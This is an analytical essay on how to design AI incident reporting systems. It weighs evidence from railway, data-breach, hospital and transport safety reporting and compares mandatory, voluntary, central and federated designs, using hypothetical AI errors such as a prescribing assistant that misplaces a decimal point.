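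This evidence is encouraging but not conclusive. The railway regulator sponsored the evaluation, and one of its five authors worked there. Railways were not assigned to the system at random, so the sites that took part may have been readier to improve than others. Accident numbers can also change a lot for other reasons. According to GAO, train accidents caused by human error fell by 37% nationally between 2007 and 2009, from 1,047 to 656, when very few workers could use the system and a recession was reducing traffic. With only four sites, it is hard to separate the effect of reporting from changes like these. Both freight companies that had hosted pilots, Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific, had left the programme by the time the evaluation came out.

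Data breach laws offer more cases to compare. Between 2003 and 2018, all fifty American states passed laws that require organisations to tell people when someone has gained unauthorised access to their personal data. Some states also require notice to the attorney general (the state's chief legal officer) or a similar regulator. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, examined whether such provisions reduced identity theft, which he measured by the number of identity theft reports per 100,000 residents in data the Federal Trade Commission collects from consumers and many public agencies.

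Kesari illustrates a simple way to estimate the effect of a breach law by comparing Colorado, which adopted one, with New Mexico, which did not. Between 2006 and 2007, Colorado's rate fell from 92.5 to 89 reports per 100,000 people, while New Mexico's rose from 83 to 87.5. If Colorado's rate would also have risen by 4.5 without the law, it would have reached 97. The estimated effect of the law is then 89 − 97 = −8, a reduction of eight reports per 100,000 people.

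The weakness of this method is that New Mexico may not be a good guide to what would have happened in Colorado. For his actual results, Kesari compared each state that adopted a provision with a "synthetic" version of itself. This is a weighted average of states without the provision, with weights chosen so that the average closely matches the real state's rate before the change. The gap that opens up afterwards is the estimated effect. Kesari averaged these gaps across the states that adopted each provision:

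| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Organisations must tell the people affected | −5.55% |
| They must notify a state regulator | −9.58% |
| They must notify credit reporting agencies | −7.71% |
| They must give notice within a set time | −9.32% |
| Consumers can sue | −3.40% |
| The law covers encrypted data if the key was stolen too | −11.46% |
| Organisations must report even breaches they judge to be low-risk | +4.91% |

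Wei and Heim put the effect of notifying attorneys general at 10.1% and the effect of the encryption rule at 13.1%, perhaps using figures from an earlier version of the study. The published figures are slightly lower but support the same conclusion.

The encryption rule closed a loophole. Most states exempt encrypted data from breach reporting because a thief cannot read it without the key, but many of the exemptions did not specify whether they still applied if the thief also took the key. Wei and Heim treat this as a case of companies using a gap in the law to avoid reporting, much as the carmakers did. That may have happened, but Kesari found only that the more exact rule was associated with less reported identity theft, and did not measure how often companies failed to report breaches. He notes that the California legislators who closed the loophole expected the change to work mainly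 by encouraging businesses to adopt encryption.

These figures have other limits. Many victims never report identity theft, and only some states' agencies feed complaints directly into the federal data. National companies may also follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, which would hide part of a law's effect. Kesari cites a study by Greenwood and Vaaler that found no effect on the number of breaches or identity theft reports. Sullivan and Maniff agree with Kesari that notifying regulators helps, but they associated the encryption rules with more identity theft. Telling regulators probably has a moderate benefit, but its exact size is uncertain.

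It is also unclear why notification would help. Wei and Heim suggest deterrence. Kesari thinks the results fit better with people protecting themselves once they learn of a breach, for example by freezing their credit so that nobody can open an account in their name. He also sees a role for regulators in investigating breaches and recovering money for victims, and says his method cannot separate these mechanisms.

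Fear of losing customers does not seem to be a strong deterrent. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) studied the American hardware chain Home Depot, from which criminals stole 56 million card numbers in 2014. They compared 188 Home Depot stores within three miles of a Lowe's, its main rival, with 114 that were not. If customers wanted to punish Home Depot, sales should have fallen more at the stores near a Lowe's. They found no such difference in the weeks after the breach became public.

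The margin of error for sales includes a relative fall of up to roughly 16%. The estimate for customer visits is more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The comparison would also miss a loss that affected all the stores equally. Still, the study gives little reason to expect that publicity alone will make companies careful.

If Kesari's explanation is right, an AI reporting system would do the most good by warning people who can still protect themselves. A hospital that hears about the decimal fault can switch the assistant off or tell its pharmacists to check every dose. A report that stays in a regulator's files until an investigation ends would not help that hospital, even if it later led to a large fine.

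The last row of the table suggests that requiring organisations to disclose every breach may do harm. Identity theft reports rose where organisations had to disclose even breaches they judged harmless. Kesari doubts that the extra notices caused identity theft directly. One possibility he suggests is that where harmless breaches were exempt, organisations had to investigate a breach properly to qualify, and this improved their security. Without the exemption, they had less reason to investigate.

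### How far the comparison with AI holds

Wei and Heim are unsure whether aviation's voluntary system is a suitable model for AI. One difficulty is that so many sectors use AI. Pilots, controllers and mechanics work in one industry and know where to report a problem, while the people who see a language model fail may work in unrelated fields.

Pesticides are a closer parallel in this respect, since they can harm farm workers, people who live near the fields, and consumers far away. The reporting network for them includes poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, most state governments and several federal and international bodies. A reporting system can therefore work across many sectors, but it will probably be more complicated than the one NASA runs. Pesticide harms are also easier to trace than AI harms, because a doctor who suspects poisoning can often test for a particular chemical,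 while no blood test can show that a patient's wrong dose came from an AI model.

AI products also change much faster. An aircraft type may fly for decades, so a lesson about its controls stays useful for a long time. A developer may replace a language model within months, and the new version may stop dropping decimal points but make some other mistake. Reports about how people use the technology should stay useful for longer. If nurses stop double-checking a system after two weeks because it is usually right, they may well do the same with its successor. Rapid change also makes reporting systems harder to evaluate. The railway study took more than ten years, and an AI developer could have replaced its models many times in that period.

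Secrecy is a greater obstacle in AI than in aviation. Airlines compete, but a pilot's account of a confusing chart reveals nothing of commercial value. To explain why a model failed, a developer might have to describe its training data or methods. Wei and Heim note that AI companies have been reluctant to share such information. A reporting system could still collect useful accounts of what happened without it. A hospital, for example, can check the doses an AI assistant recommends without knowing how the developer trained it. But engineers at other companies would learn less from these accounts.

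Unlike aviation and the railways, AI companies have almost no unions. Some of the FAA's voluntary programmes operate in partnership with unions, and Ranney and colleagues found that workers' help in carrying out changes was essential on the railways. An engineer who reports a fault at an AI company may have nobody to negotiate protection or to help if a manager retaliates. This matters less for people who use AI at work. Many nurses and teachers belong to unions, and they may see incidents that the developer's staff never hear about. An AI incident reporting system based on the aviation model would let them report directly, while one based on the railway model would first need an agreement with their employer, and perhaps with the developer too.

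The railway experience also shows that a voluntary reporting system's membership count can be misleading. A few companies develop the most capable AI models, just as a few dominate American rail freight. A voluntary system could sign up hundreds of small AI firms and still miss most incidents if two or three of the largest developers stayed out. Close cooperation with those developers would bring in more reports, but Wei and Heim point out that a collaborative relationship like the one between the FAA and airlines could raise fears that the AI industry would capture its regulator.

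Finally, developers cannot always fix an AI model the way they fix ordinary software. Wei and Heim contrast security flaws, which a company may be able to patch, with AI safety failures, which happen with some probability and are harder to remove from the model. Suppose the developer retrains the prescribing assistant and wants to show that it now misplaces a decimal point less than once in 50,000 prescriptions. The developer would need about 150,000 test prescriptions without a mistake to be 95% confident of this. After 10,000 perfect results, the true error rate could still be as high as three in 10,000.

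Aviation has a similar problem, because pilots' mistakes can't be fixed with a software patch either. When tired crews keep misreading a chart, the industry can redraw the chart, add a check or change the schedule. Similarly, the hospital could install a simple program that blocks any dose above the drug's safe limit, whichever model wrote the prescription.

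## Which events should be reported, by whom and how quickly?

Wei and Heim break the design of an AI incident reporting system into seven choices. The table applies them to two proposals that differ on most of them. One is the neutral third party that Brundage and colleagues suggested in 2020. The other is from *AI Incidents* (2025), in which Dixon and Frase work out what companies should have to report under the mandatory part of their 2024 framework.

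| Choice | Options | Brundage and colleagues, 2020 | Dixon and Frase, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning, accountability | Mainly learning | Both |
| Who submits and receives reports | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments | Developers report to a neutral third party | Developers, operators and deployers report to an independent outside body |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Any undesired or unexpected behaviour | Safety and rights harms, with security flaws as possible causes |
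| Level of risk | Hazards, situations, near misses, harm events | Anything from misbehaviour in a laboratory to actual harm | Near misses and harm events |
| Enforcement | Voluntary, mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential, anonymous | The third party removes names | Depends on the scheme |
| Action after a report | Information sharing, disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Sharing through a database | Sharing and research, with investigation of significant incidents |

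An AI incident may involve a safety hazard that endangers people or a security flaw that leaves the system open to attack. Wei and Heim point out that other users need to hear about a safety hazard, but news of a security flaw can help attackers. An incident can also harm people's rights without injuring anyone, for example if a shop's face recognition system wrongly flags Black, Latino and Asian customers as likely shoplifters. Most of the reporting systems Wei and Heim reviewed do not take both safety and rights reports.

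One event can involve a security breach, an injury and discrimination. This would happen if an intruder tampered with a hospital's prescribing assistant so that it gave worse doses to patients from one ethnic group. The hospital would find it simpler to send one report to an office that passed it to the right specialists than to work out which of three forms to use.

### What a report would contain

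Dixon and Frase drew their list of what a report should contain from AI databases, policy documents, and reporting schemes in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. At the OECD, Perset and colleagues started with 88 possible items from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and an international portal for product recalls. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 to fill gaps, for a total of 29. Sidhu and colleagues compared both lists with a European Commission form, then wrote their own template in 2026.

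All three ask for an account of the event, the kind of harm and the AI system involved. They differ more on causes, technical detail and the people affected:

| | Dixon and Frase | Perset and colleagues | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | Technical factors, such as poisoned data, kept apart from others, such as weak governance or misuse | A compulsory question about the system's role, with answers such as "direct cause", "contributing factor" and "human error"; optional questions about data and models | Suspected factors only, with "unknown" as a possible answer |
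| Technical detail | Standard documents describing the system, the model and its training data | Name, version, task and degree of autonomy, all optional | Name, version and intended use required; architecture and settings optional |
| Affected people | Whether they used the system, whether one group suffered more, whether they could opt out and whether anyone can repair the harm | Categories such as children, workers and businesses, with numbers optional | A required description, plus separate counts of users and non-users |

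The question about non-users matters in the hospital case because the doctor used the assistant and the patient did not. A form that counted only affected users would leave out the patient in intensive care. Sidhu and colleagues criticise the European Commission's form for focusing narrowly on users.

The OECD's seven compulsory items are a title, a description, the system's role in the event, information about the person reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. A hospital could submit a valid report without naming the assistant or giving a date, and nobody could use that report to warn other hospitals that had bought the assistant. The OECD left these details optional because it wants anyone to be able to report, and a patient may not know which product the doctor used. Countries can make more items compulsory, and it would be sensible to require companies to name the system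 while letting patients leave the field blank.

Dixon and Frase ask for the most technical detail. They would require documents such as a model card, which describes a model's intended use, how its developer tested it and what data went into it. The card could help researchers find out whether models with similar training fail in similar ways, but it would not explain why the assistant dropped a decimal point in one prescription. To find that out, an investigator would need the doctor's note, the assistant's output and the exact version and settings in use that night. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies keep such records, though they acknowledge that detailed logs put users' privacy at risk.

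How much a form should ask depends on whether anyone will follow up. If investigators follow up every serious case, the first report only needs enough detail for them to start work. If nobody does, the report has to include all the information researchers will need about the event. Sidhu and colleagues note that experts have not agreed on which of these purposes reports should serve. This probably explains much of the difference between the templates.

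### Where to set the threshold

Near-miss reporting in other industries tends to be voluntary, according to Wei and Heim. Dixon and Frase would require AI companies to report near misses, such as a self-driving car that runs a stop sign when no other car is around. They argue that near misses resemble harm events except in their outcome, and may also reveal what prevented the harm. They would keep hazard reporting voluntary, partly because requiring reports of every hazard could overwhelm the system.

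Near misses can greatly outnumber serious injuries. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and 82% caused none. The study itself, *Rates of safety incident reporting in MRI* (Mansouri, Aran and colleagues, 2016), gives slightly different figures. It examined 1,290 reports about scans at a large academic medical centre and found that about 75% of the incidents caused no harm, 24% caused minor or temporary harm, and 0.8% caused major harm or death.

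Suppose 10,000 AI incidents have roughly the same mix: 80 with major harm, 2,400 with minor harm and 7,520 near misses. Suppose also that 500 different faults cause 20 incidents each, and an official spends 30 minutes on every report. The office recognises a fault after one report of major harm, which it investigates at once, or after three reports of minor harm or near misses.

| Rule | Reports received | Staff time | Faults missed, out of 500 |
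|---|---|---|---|
| Major harm only | 80 | 40 hours | 426 |
| All harm, however slight | 2,480 | 1,240 hours | 45 |
| Everything, near misses included | 10,000 | 5,000 hours | 0 |
| Tiered: major harm mandatory, a third of the rest reported voluntarily | 3,387 | 1,694 hours | 7 |
| Tiered: major harm mandatory, 5% of the rest reported voluntarily | 576 | 288 hours | 394 |

The rule that covers only major harm produces few reports but misses most faults. The chance that none of a fault's 20 incidents causes major harm is 0.992 to the power of 20, or about 85%. On average, a fault would cause 125 incidents before the first report of major harm reached the office. If people reported every incident, the office would recognise the fault by the third.

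The tiered rule can do almost as well as the rule that covers everything, for a third of the work, but only if people file voluntary reports. The one-third reporting rate may be achievable. AuntMinnieEurope's *MRI safety survey finds two-thirds of incidents go unreported* (2021) describes a Swedish study in which staff appear to have reported about a third of incidents. But hospitals have spent decades encouraging people to report, and AI companies might start much closer to 5%. A government that chose tiers would therefore have to spend money on confidentiality, feedback and publicity as well as on staff to read the reports.

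The example makes the major-harm rule look worse than it might be in practice, because all the faults in it are equally dangerous. Under any of these rules, the office would soon learn of a fault that often causes serious injuries, and many of the 426 missed faults might never have hurt anyone badly. The rule would work worst for a fault that people nearly always catch. The pharmacist might correct the decimal error 500 times before the night shift missed it once, and the office would hear only about the last case.

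Nobody knows what mix of incidents AI will produce. Even in medicine, the figures vary widely. HealthManagement's *The Role and Value of Incident Reporting in Radiology* (2015) gives estimates of between 3 and 300 near misses for every event that harms a patient. *Detecting Patient Safety Errors by Characterizing Incidents Reported by Medical Imaging Staff* covers 7,287 incidents, of which 0.8% caused serious harm, 28% caused no harm, and 26% had an unknown or unrecorded outcome. These percentages cover only the incidents that staff chose to report, so they partly reflect what staff thought worth reporting.

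A duty to report near misses would be hard to enforce. Outsiders rarely discover hidden near misses, so only a very large penalty would deter companies from hiding them. Wei and Heim find a consensus that nobody should punish people for reporting their own near misses. A company might then face a huge fine for hiding a near miss and none for causing it, which is logical but would be hard to defend in a legislature.

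Voluntary reporting may miss harms that look trivial one at a time, which Sidhu and colleagues mention as an argument for requiring reports of all incidents. If a recruitment system marks down thousands of older applicants by a few points each, no single applicant has much to report. But a company that had to report every incident would still need to recognise the pattern, so a duty to test for such effects might catch more of them.

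### Burden and overload

In the example, reading 10,000 reports would keep about three officials busy for a year, which a national government could easily afford. But popular AI products could produce far more reports. If the prescribing assistant drafted three million prescriptions a year and staff corrected a dangerous error in one in every 200, it alone would generate 15,000 near misses. The hospitals would also have to write the reports, which would probably take longer than reading them.

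Separate reports would be wasteful for errors this common. The developer could instead send a monthly count with a few typical examples and the number of prescriptions drafted, so the office could calculate a rate. Individual reports would be more useful for unfamiliar errors and for errors that nearly killed someone.

An open system also attracts reports that aren't about incidents. *Implementation and operation of incident learning across a newly‐created health system* describes three radiotherapy departments whose staff submitted 1,125 reports in 23 months. At the main site, only 15% concerned radiation incidents or near misses. Another 36% were about operational matters such as scheduling visits, and 34% described unsafe conditions, for instance planning delays that forced staff to rush the start of treatment. About half of the main site's reports therefore had an obvious bearing on safety.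 The share would probably be lower for a public AI form, since many people would use it to complain about chatbots they found annoying.

Sorting reports before studying them is much of the solution to overload. *Radiation incident learning in multi‐site centers* describes a hospital network where the person reporting an incident gives it an initial harm score, from "no harm" to "death". A committee then reviews every report, sets the final score and decides which cases need a closer look.

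Sorting would also help the office in the example. If it had only 2,000 hours, it could read 4,000 of its 10,000 reports. If it picked them at random, it would leave about 48 of the 80 reports of major harm unread. If it sorted them by severity first, it could read all 80 in the first 40 hours. This works only if the people reporting describe the severity honestly, and a company that feared an investigation might call a serious injury minor. The office could discourage this by checking a random sample of the reports marked as less serious.

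### Vague definitions

If the rules are unclear, an office may receive too many of the wrong reports and too few of the right ones. Germany's Federal Office for Radiation Protection receives reports of significant incidents in medical X-ray procedures. By October 2023 it had reached a conclusion on 355 reports, according to *Significant incidents during X-ray exposures in humans*. It could not see why 82 of them counted as incidents, and it judged another 21 not to be significant, so 29% did not meet the standard. Only 24 of the 77 reports about interventional procedures, in which doctors use X-rays to guide treatment, were about significant incidents, compared with 228 of the 278 about diagnostic X-rays.

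People can also fail to report an event because they are unsure whether it counts. Kuzma (2018), in *Study Shows Human Factors Discourage Radiology Staff from Reporting Safety Events*, describes a large American radiology department where only about half of the employees reported every safety event. Reasons for not reporting included doubt about what counted as reportable, reluctance to challenge authority and a feeling that nobody would listen. A better definition of a reportable event would reduce the doubt but would not address the other two reasons.

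Wei and Heim list several ways to define what should be reported, including thresholds based on outcomes, on a system's behaviour and on breaches of procedure, as well as lists of reportable incidents and an invitation to report anything. They do not say which would suit AI best. An outcome such as "an injury that requires intensive care" is easy to recognise, but the report comes only after a patient has been harmed. A behaviour such as "a drafted dose at least ten times too high" gives earlier warning, but someone has to write such a rule for every important use of AI. A procedural rule, such as requiring a report whenever a ward stops double-checking the assistant, is easy to apply but would produce many reports of events that put nobody in danger.

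Even carefully written rules may miss incidents. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs escalation and tried them on ten real and constructed cases, including cyberattacks, psychological harm, and risks from several AI systems interacting. They found that the criteria depended on supporting infrastructure, including agreed definitions, and that some patterns in the design of such rules lead people to systematically overlook incidents. Ten cases are too few to show how often this would happen, but a legislature could easily test its rules on past incidents before passing a law.

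Vagueness is a stronger objection to a mandatory system than to a voluntary one, because companies can be fined for misunderstanding a mandatory rule. This is another reason to combine a short, exact list of grave events that companies must report with a voluntary channel for everything else. Dixon and Frase expect regulators to refine the scope of the duty once they have more data. If the mandatory list starts narrow, regulators can use the voluntary reports to decide what to add.

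### Early notice, then a fuller account

Speed and accuracy conflict in incident reporting. When an AI system fails at one hospital, other hospitals need a warning within hours, but the developer may take months to find the cause. In phased reporting, a company sends a short notice soon after discovering a serious incident and adds details as it learns them. Wei and Heim think this may suit high-severity AI incidents. The first notice would let officials decide whether to respond while the company investigates.

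In the hospital case, it could work as follows:

- On the first day, the hospital reports the assistant's name and version, and that a patient received ten times the intended dose. It gives the cause as unknown. Officials warn other hospitals that use the assistant.
- Two weeks later, the developer adds that it has searched its logs and estimates that the same error occurred in 140 other prescriptions, most of which staff corrected.
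- After three months, the developer explains how untidy notes caused the error, what it has changed and how it tested the new version.

Sidhu and colleagues designed their template for this sequence. The office gives the first report a number, which later reports repeat so that officials can link them. For dates and numbers of people affected, the reporter marks each answer as known, estimated or unknown. This should make companies less afraid to report early, because an estimate that turns out wrong is not a false statement. Officials can also judge how far to rely on an early figure, which matters because a false alarm could lead hospitals to switch off a useful system.

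Phased reporting can stall if nobody insists on the later reports. The German radiation office had received 383 initial reports by its cut-off date and closed all but 28 of the cases. A determined authority can therefore keep up, at least at that scale.

The laws that already require reports set deadlines of between 24 hours and 15 days, depending on the danger. A deadline that runs from the incident itself may pass before the company knows that anything is wrong, but one that runs from detection gives more time to a company that looks less carefully. The template therefore has separate fields for when an incident began and when someone detected it, so officials can see how long it went unnoticed. Sidhu and colleagues also suggest that companies set targets for how quickly they detect incidents, and face consequences such as an external audit if they miss them.

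Automatic monitoring will not find every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. These incidents were failures in running the services, and software can probably detect such failures more easily than a slightly wrong answer that harms someone in another organisation.

### Who should report

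If only the developer had to report, harm that only the hospital knew about would be missed. Reports from the hospital alone would have little technical detail. If both had to report serious harm, they would sometimes report the same event, but duplicates can be useful. In the study of wildlife collisions that Wei and Heim cite, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that also came from other sources.

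Officials would still have to match duplicate reports, however, much as the editors of the AI Incident Database match news articles. A report number can link the hospital's first report to its second, but the developer may not know that number when it files its own.

Employees may know about incidents that their managers would rather not report. They need more protection than companies do, because they can lose their jobs. According to Wei and Heim, fear of being identified reduces the number of reports and can change which kinds of incidents people report. The template by Sidhu and colleagues appears to require the reporter's full name and affiliation, so an office that wanted reports from worried engineers would have to change it.

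Users and patients can report harm that neither company has noticed. Dixon and Frase propose a shorter form for the public, covering little more than the event, the AI system and the circumstances. According to Wei and Heim, one emergency department learned of new incidents most often from staff reports, but it learned of others from patients, families and the hospital's risk managers.

Many users will contact the company first, if they can find out how. Sidhu and colleagues looked for reporting channels in the published safety frameworks of 11 leading AI companies and found explicit ones in six. The other five may well have channels that their frameworks do not mention. Companies could have a duty to pass serious complaints on to the relevant agency, so that a patient, for example, would not need to know which one to contact.

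Outside researchers mostly find hazards. A specialist who tests the assistant with untidy notes may discover the decimal fault before any patient is at risk, but has no victim, date or location to put on an incident form. Wei and Heim suggest that flaws like this may need a separate reporting channel. A researcher's report should include the steps for reproducing the fault, which an injured patient would probably be unable to provide. The OECD's framework has an optional field for these steps.

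The American aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different kinds of employee, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians, while the Food and Drug Administration has one main system with different forms for different people. A single system seems better for AI, because a teacher or nurse who sees a chatbot fail once a year is unlikely to remember which of eight programmes to use.

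### Reporting before anything goes wrong

Incident reports tell officials little about systems that have not yet failed. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose that frontier developers also share safety information that is not tied to any incident. They divide it into three categories:

- Development and deployment: how developers build their current models, which training runs are under way or planned, and how people use the models. Only governments would receive this, because much of it is commercially sensitive.
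- Risks and harms: the results of safety tests, evidence of dangerous capabilities such as skill at deception or cyberattacks, and incidents, including near misses. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive this.
- Mitigations: how a developer tries to keep its models safe, and when its own procedures failed or it did not follow them. The same three groups would receive this.

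Such reports would make incident reports more useful. If officials already knew which hospitals used the model behind the prescribing assistant, they could warn all of those hospitals on the day of the first injury. Usage figures would also let officials turn a count of incidents into a rate.

The proposal covers only the developers of highly capable models, so a small firm that built a prescribing assistant on its own model would not take part. It also requires much more than incident reporting does, because a company with no incidents would still have to describe its next training run. The burden would fall mostly on a few large companies with the resources to bear it. They might object more to the risk of a leak revealing their plans to competitors.

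To encourage developers to join, Kolt and colleagues suggest that only those that contribute information should receive any from the others. A developer could still submit bland summaries and receive detailed test results in return. Government officials would be better placed than competitors to notice this, because they would also see the development information.

The categories also overlap. Kolt and colleagues give the example of new alignment techniques, which can make a model more capable as well as safer. A developer could call such a technique commercially sensitive and share it only with the government, even if it would help other companies prevent accidents. Someone other than the developer would need to decide such cases.

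## Should one government body receive the reports?

Suppose a developer updates a language model, and the new version sometimes drops the word "not" when it summarises a long document. Three software firms have built products on this model. A bank reads in a summary that a customer has repaid an earlier loan when the file shows the opposite, and it lends money it never gets back. At a clinic, "should not take ibuprofen" becomes "should take ibuprofen", and a patient with kidney disease ends up in hospital. A school gets a summary of a pupil's care plan that allows her to eat nuts, but her teacher knows she can't and stops her in time.

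None of the three organisations knows about the others' problems. Each bought its software from a different firm and may not know which model the software runs on. Whether anyone discovers the common cause depends largely on where the reports go.

### Central, sectoral and federated reporting

If one body receives all the reports, an official there can search for the model's name and find the three cases together. This works only if the reports name the model, which the OECD's common form leaves optional.

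If reports go to existing sector regulators, the banking regulator hears about a bad loan and the health regulator about a medication error, but the school may have no regulator that wants its report. Each agency sees at most one odd case, and the developer may be the only party that hears about all three.

In a federated system, a search of the regulators' shared data would find the match, provided that searching it is somebody's job.

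For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose an office recognises a fault after three reports of it, and each new report is equally likely to come from any sector.

| Arrangement | Average number of reports before an office recognises the fault |
|---|---|
| One central body | 3 |
| Three sector regulators that exchange nothing | 5.0 |
| Ten sector regulators that exchange nothing | 9.7 |
| One central body whose staff misunderstand half of the reports | 6 |
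| Federated system | 3, plus any that arrive before the next exchange of data |

The advantage of pooling reports grows with the number of sectors, but a central office can lose it if its staff don't know those sectors well. Staff who don't see why a missing word in a care plan matters may do worse than three regulators who know their fields. Pooling also adds little when a fault mostly affects one sector, because that sector's regulator will soon see enough cases by itself.

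Sector regulators would still be useful once someone had found the cause. The bank has to recheck its loans and the clinic has to recheck its prescriptions, and one official probably could not advise both. Shaffer Shane's British proposal would therefore keep the existing regulators and add a central function.

### Dixon and Frase's hybrid framework

The 2024 proposal by Dixon and Frase combines three kinds of reporting, because they think each would miss too much by itself:

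- Under mandatory reporting, companies and other organisations would have to report defined incidents promptly. The clinic's injured patient would probably qualify.
- Voluntary reporting would cover events outside that duty. An engineer at one of the software firms who noticed the missing word, but knew of no harm, could report it this way.
- Citizen reporting would be open to the public, journalists and watchdog groups. The pupil's parents could use it. Dixon and Frase want the groups that biased AI systems harm most to help design this channel.

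Dixon and Frase propose that all reports go to an organisation independent of the company involved, such as a government agency, a professional association or an oversight body, but they do not choose among these. Everyone would use the same classification of harms and the same basic questions, with additions for particular fields, such as privacy rules for medicine.

An independent board would investigate the root causes of significant incidents and recommend safety measures. To help it, Dixon and Frase suggest exploring an AI equivalent of the flight recorder, which might save a "snapshot" of a model's technical data at the time of an incident. They acknowledge that companies would worry about trade secrets and security.

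Dixon and Frase call the whole framework "federated", by which they mean "a centralized framework prescribed by a singular authoritative government body". That body would set minimum requirements for other agencies and private organisations to adapt. The word usually puts more emphasis on exchanging records. Under their definition, the banking and health regulators could fill in identical forms without ever seeing each other's.

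They want common rules mainly because reporting rules in American healthcare differ from state to state. A non-profit, the National Quality Forum, publishes a list of serious events that hospitals should report. More than half of the states have based mandatory reporting on it, but some have removed or reworded items and others have used it only as a starting point for their own lists. Researchers therefore struggle to combine the states' data into national figures.

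Dixon and Frase also compare two systems that covered New York. The state's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system collected 176 from the state in roughly the same period. Part of this gap must come from different definitions, since the voluntary system was limited to deaths, permanent harm and severe temporary harm. New York used its data to write new rules against operating on the wrong patient or body part. Such errors fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, but with so few cases, the drop could easily be due to chance.

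The healthcare evidence is good support for a compulsory common standard but weaker support for a single recipient. The states' figures might have been comparable if every state had used the same list and still kept its own records.

In 2023, the National AI Advisory Committee, which advised the US government, recommended relying on existing regulators. Dixon and Frase object to this. They expect incidents to fall outside every agency's remit, as the school's near miss probably would, and some agencies to give reporting more priority than others. The committee's plan also concentrated on severe, concrete harm, so it would have missed many discriminatory decisions.

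### Overlapping duties and a single contact point

The 45 or more reporting requirements from 22 agencies that Wei and Heim mention in American cybersecurity show what can happen when each agency writes its own rules. Dixon and Frase describe several such rules, with different deadlines:

| Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Federal civilian agencies | 1 hour |
| Banks | 36 hours |
| Federally insured credit unions | 72 hours |
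| Providers of critical infrastructure | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom |

Listed companies also have to disclose breaches under Securities and Exchange Commission rules. After one attack, a listed bank could have to report separately to its banking regulator, the federal cybersecurity agency and its investors while its engineers were still trying to get the intruder out. The number of requirements does not show how much of this work is wasted, since the agencies may need different facts, but few of them would need different definitions of an incident.

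AI reporting could also end up split among agencies with different rules. Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* describes draft legislation for a separate scheme at the Defense Department, with its own definitions and its own protection for contractors who report in good faith. CSET has recommended that Congress have the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, lead a working group of oversight agencies on common reporting. If the agencies agreed on a form before they wrote their rules, they would have less to reconcile later.

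The Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of oil spills and other emergencies and forwards each one to the agency responsible. A similar center for AI would partly solve the problem. The school would have one number to call, and the center's staff, instead of the school, would have to work out who should deal with a missing word in a care plan.

However, the school's report might have no obvious recipient, whereas a report of an oil spill usually has one. Forwarding would also separate the three reports again, since the loan report would go to one agency and the prescription report to another. To find the common cause, the centre would have to keep copies and employ people to compare them, as well as forwarding the reports.

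### Should the recipient be able to punish?

In the industries Wei and Heim reviewed, regulators usually run the mandatory systems, and other agencies mostly help with reports meant for learning. A regulator can act on the reports it receives, and they cite evidence that products become safer when the public can report problems to a regulator. People may trust a non-regulator more because it cannot fine anyone, as pilots trust NASA.

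Regulators may also have a reason not to ask for reports at all. If a health regulator had approved the clinic's software, every report about it would raise questions about the approval. Wei and Heim think non-regulators are better insulated from this kind of pressure.

A government can give the body that receives reports the power to obtain facts without the power to punish. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, has no regulatory authority. Yet operators must report significant accidents to it, and its investigators can visit the site, read flight logs and maintenance records, and interview staff. They also use data from recorders on aircraft, ships and cars.

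Outside experts and companies can take part in NTSB investigations. According to Wei and Heim, this makes the process more collaborative, as do the board's insulation from politics and its lack of regulatory power. They also say companies are more willing to take part because they gain access to information about the accident.

The board is also a useful precedent for AI because it investigates accidents on aircraft, railways, ships, roads and pipelines, which have different regulators. An equivalent for AI could investigate the missing word at both the bank and the school without having to know how to regulate either.

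The National Transportation Safety Board's weakness is that it cannot make anyone follow its advice. It publishes a "Most Wanted List" of safety measures, but it could only urge states to ban drivers from using personal electronic devices. When airline safety requires new rules, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes them. After the crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407, the FAA raised the minimum flying experience for co-pilots to 1,500 hours.

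The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, by contrast, can enforce its own rules. Between 2016 and 2021, it investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems. In 2021 it ordered companies to report such crashes, and by May 2023 it had recorded 522. Dixon and Frase think the order probably contributed to the increase. The two figures are not quite comparable, since an agency investigates only some of the crashes it knows about, but such an order clearly brings in information.

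The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), which summarises a closed discussion among 36 experts from 12 countries, describes a difficulty particular to AI. Government AI safety institutes have much of the technical knowledge, and companies let them test models before release partly because the institutes cannot punish anyone. Regulators can punish companies but often lack the skill to interpret a report about a model, and they have few formal channels to the institutes.

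The report recommends keeping the roles separate and building those channels. Its recommendations gained notable support in the discussion but were not a consensus. This recommendation seems sensible, but companies will be less frank with an institute if they suspect that everything they say will reach a regulator. The institute would need clear rules about what it passes on, and companies would need to know them in advance.

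### A national database in the United States

Several American groups want one federal body to receive the reports, and most have settled on NIST, the federal standards institute. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, initially suggested the Department of Homeland Security. In 2023 it proposed a central database there for AI failures and misuse in all industries, as Virtualization Review (2023) reported.

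A year later the federation published Croxton and colleagues' proposal for a voluntary hub, probably at NIST. They chose NIST because it works closely with companies without regulating them and already runs a national database of software vulnerabilities. They considered the federal cybersecurity agency, but saw no reason to think it understood algorithmic discrimination or chemical and biological weapons.

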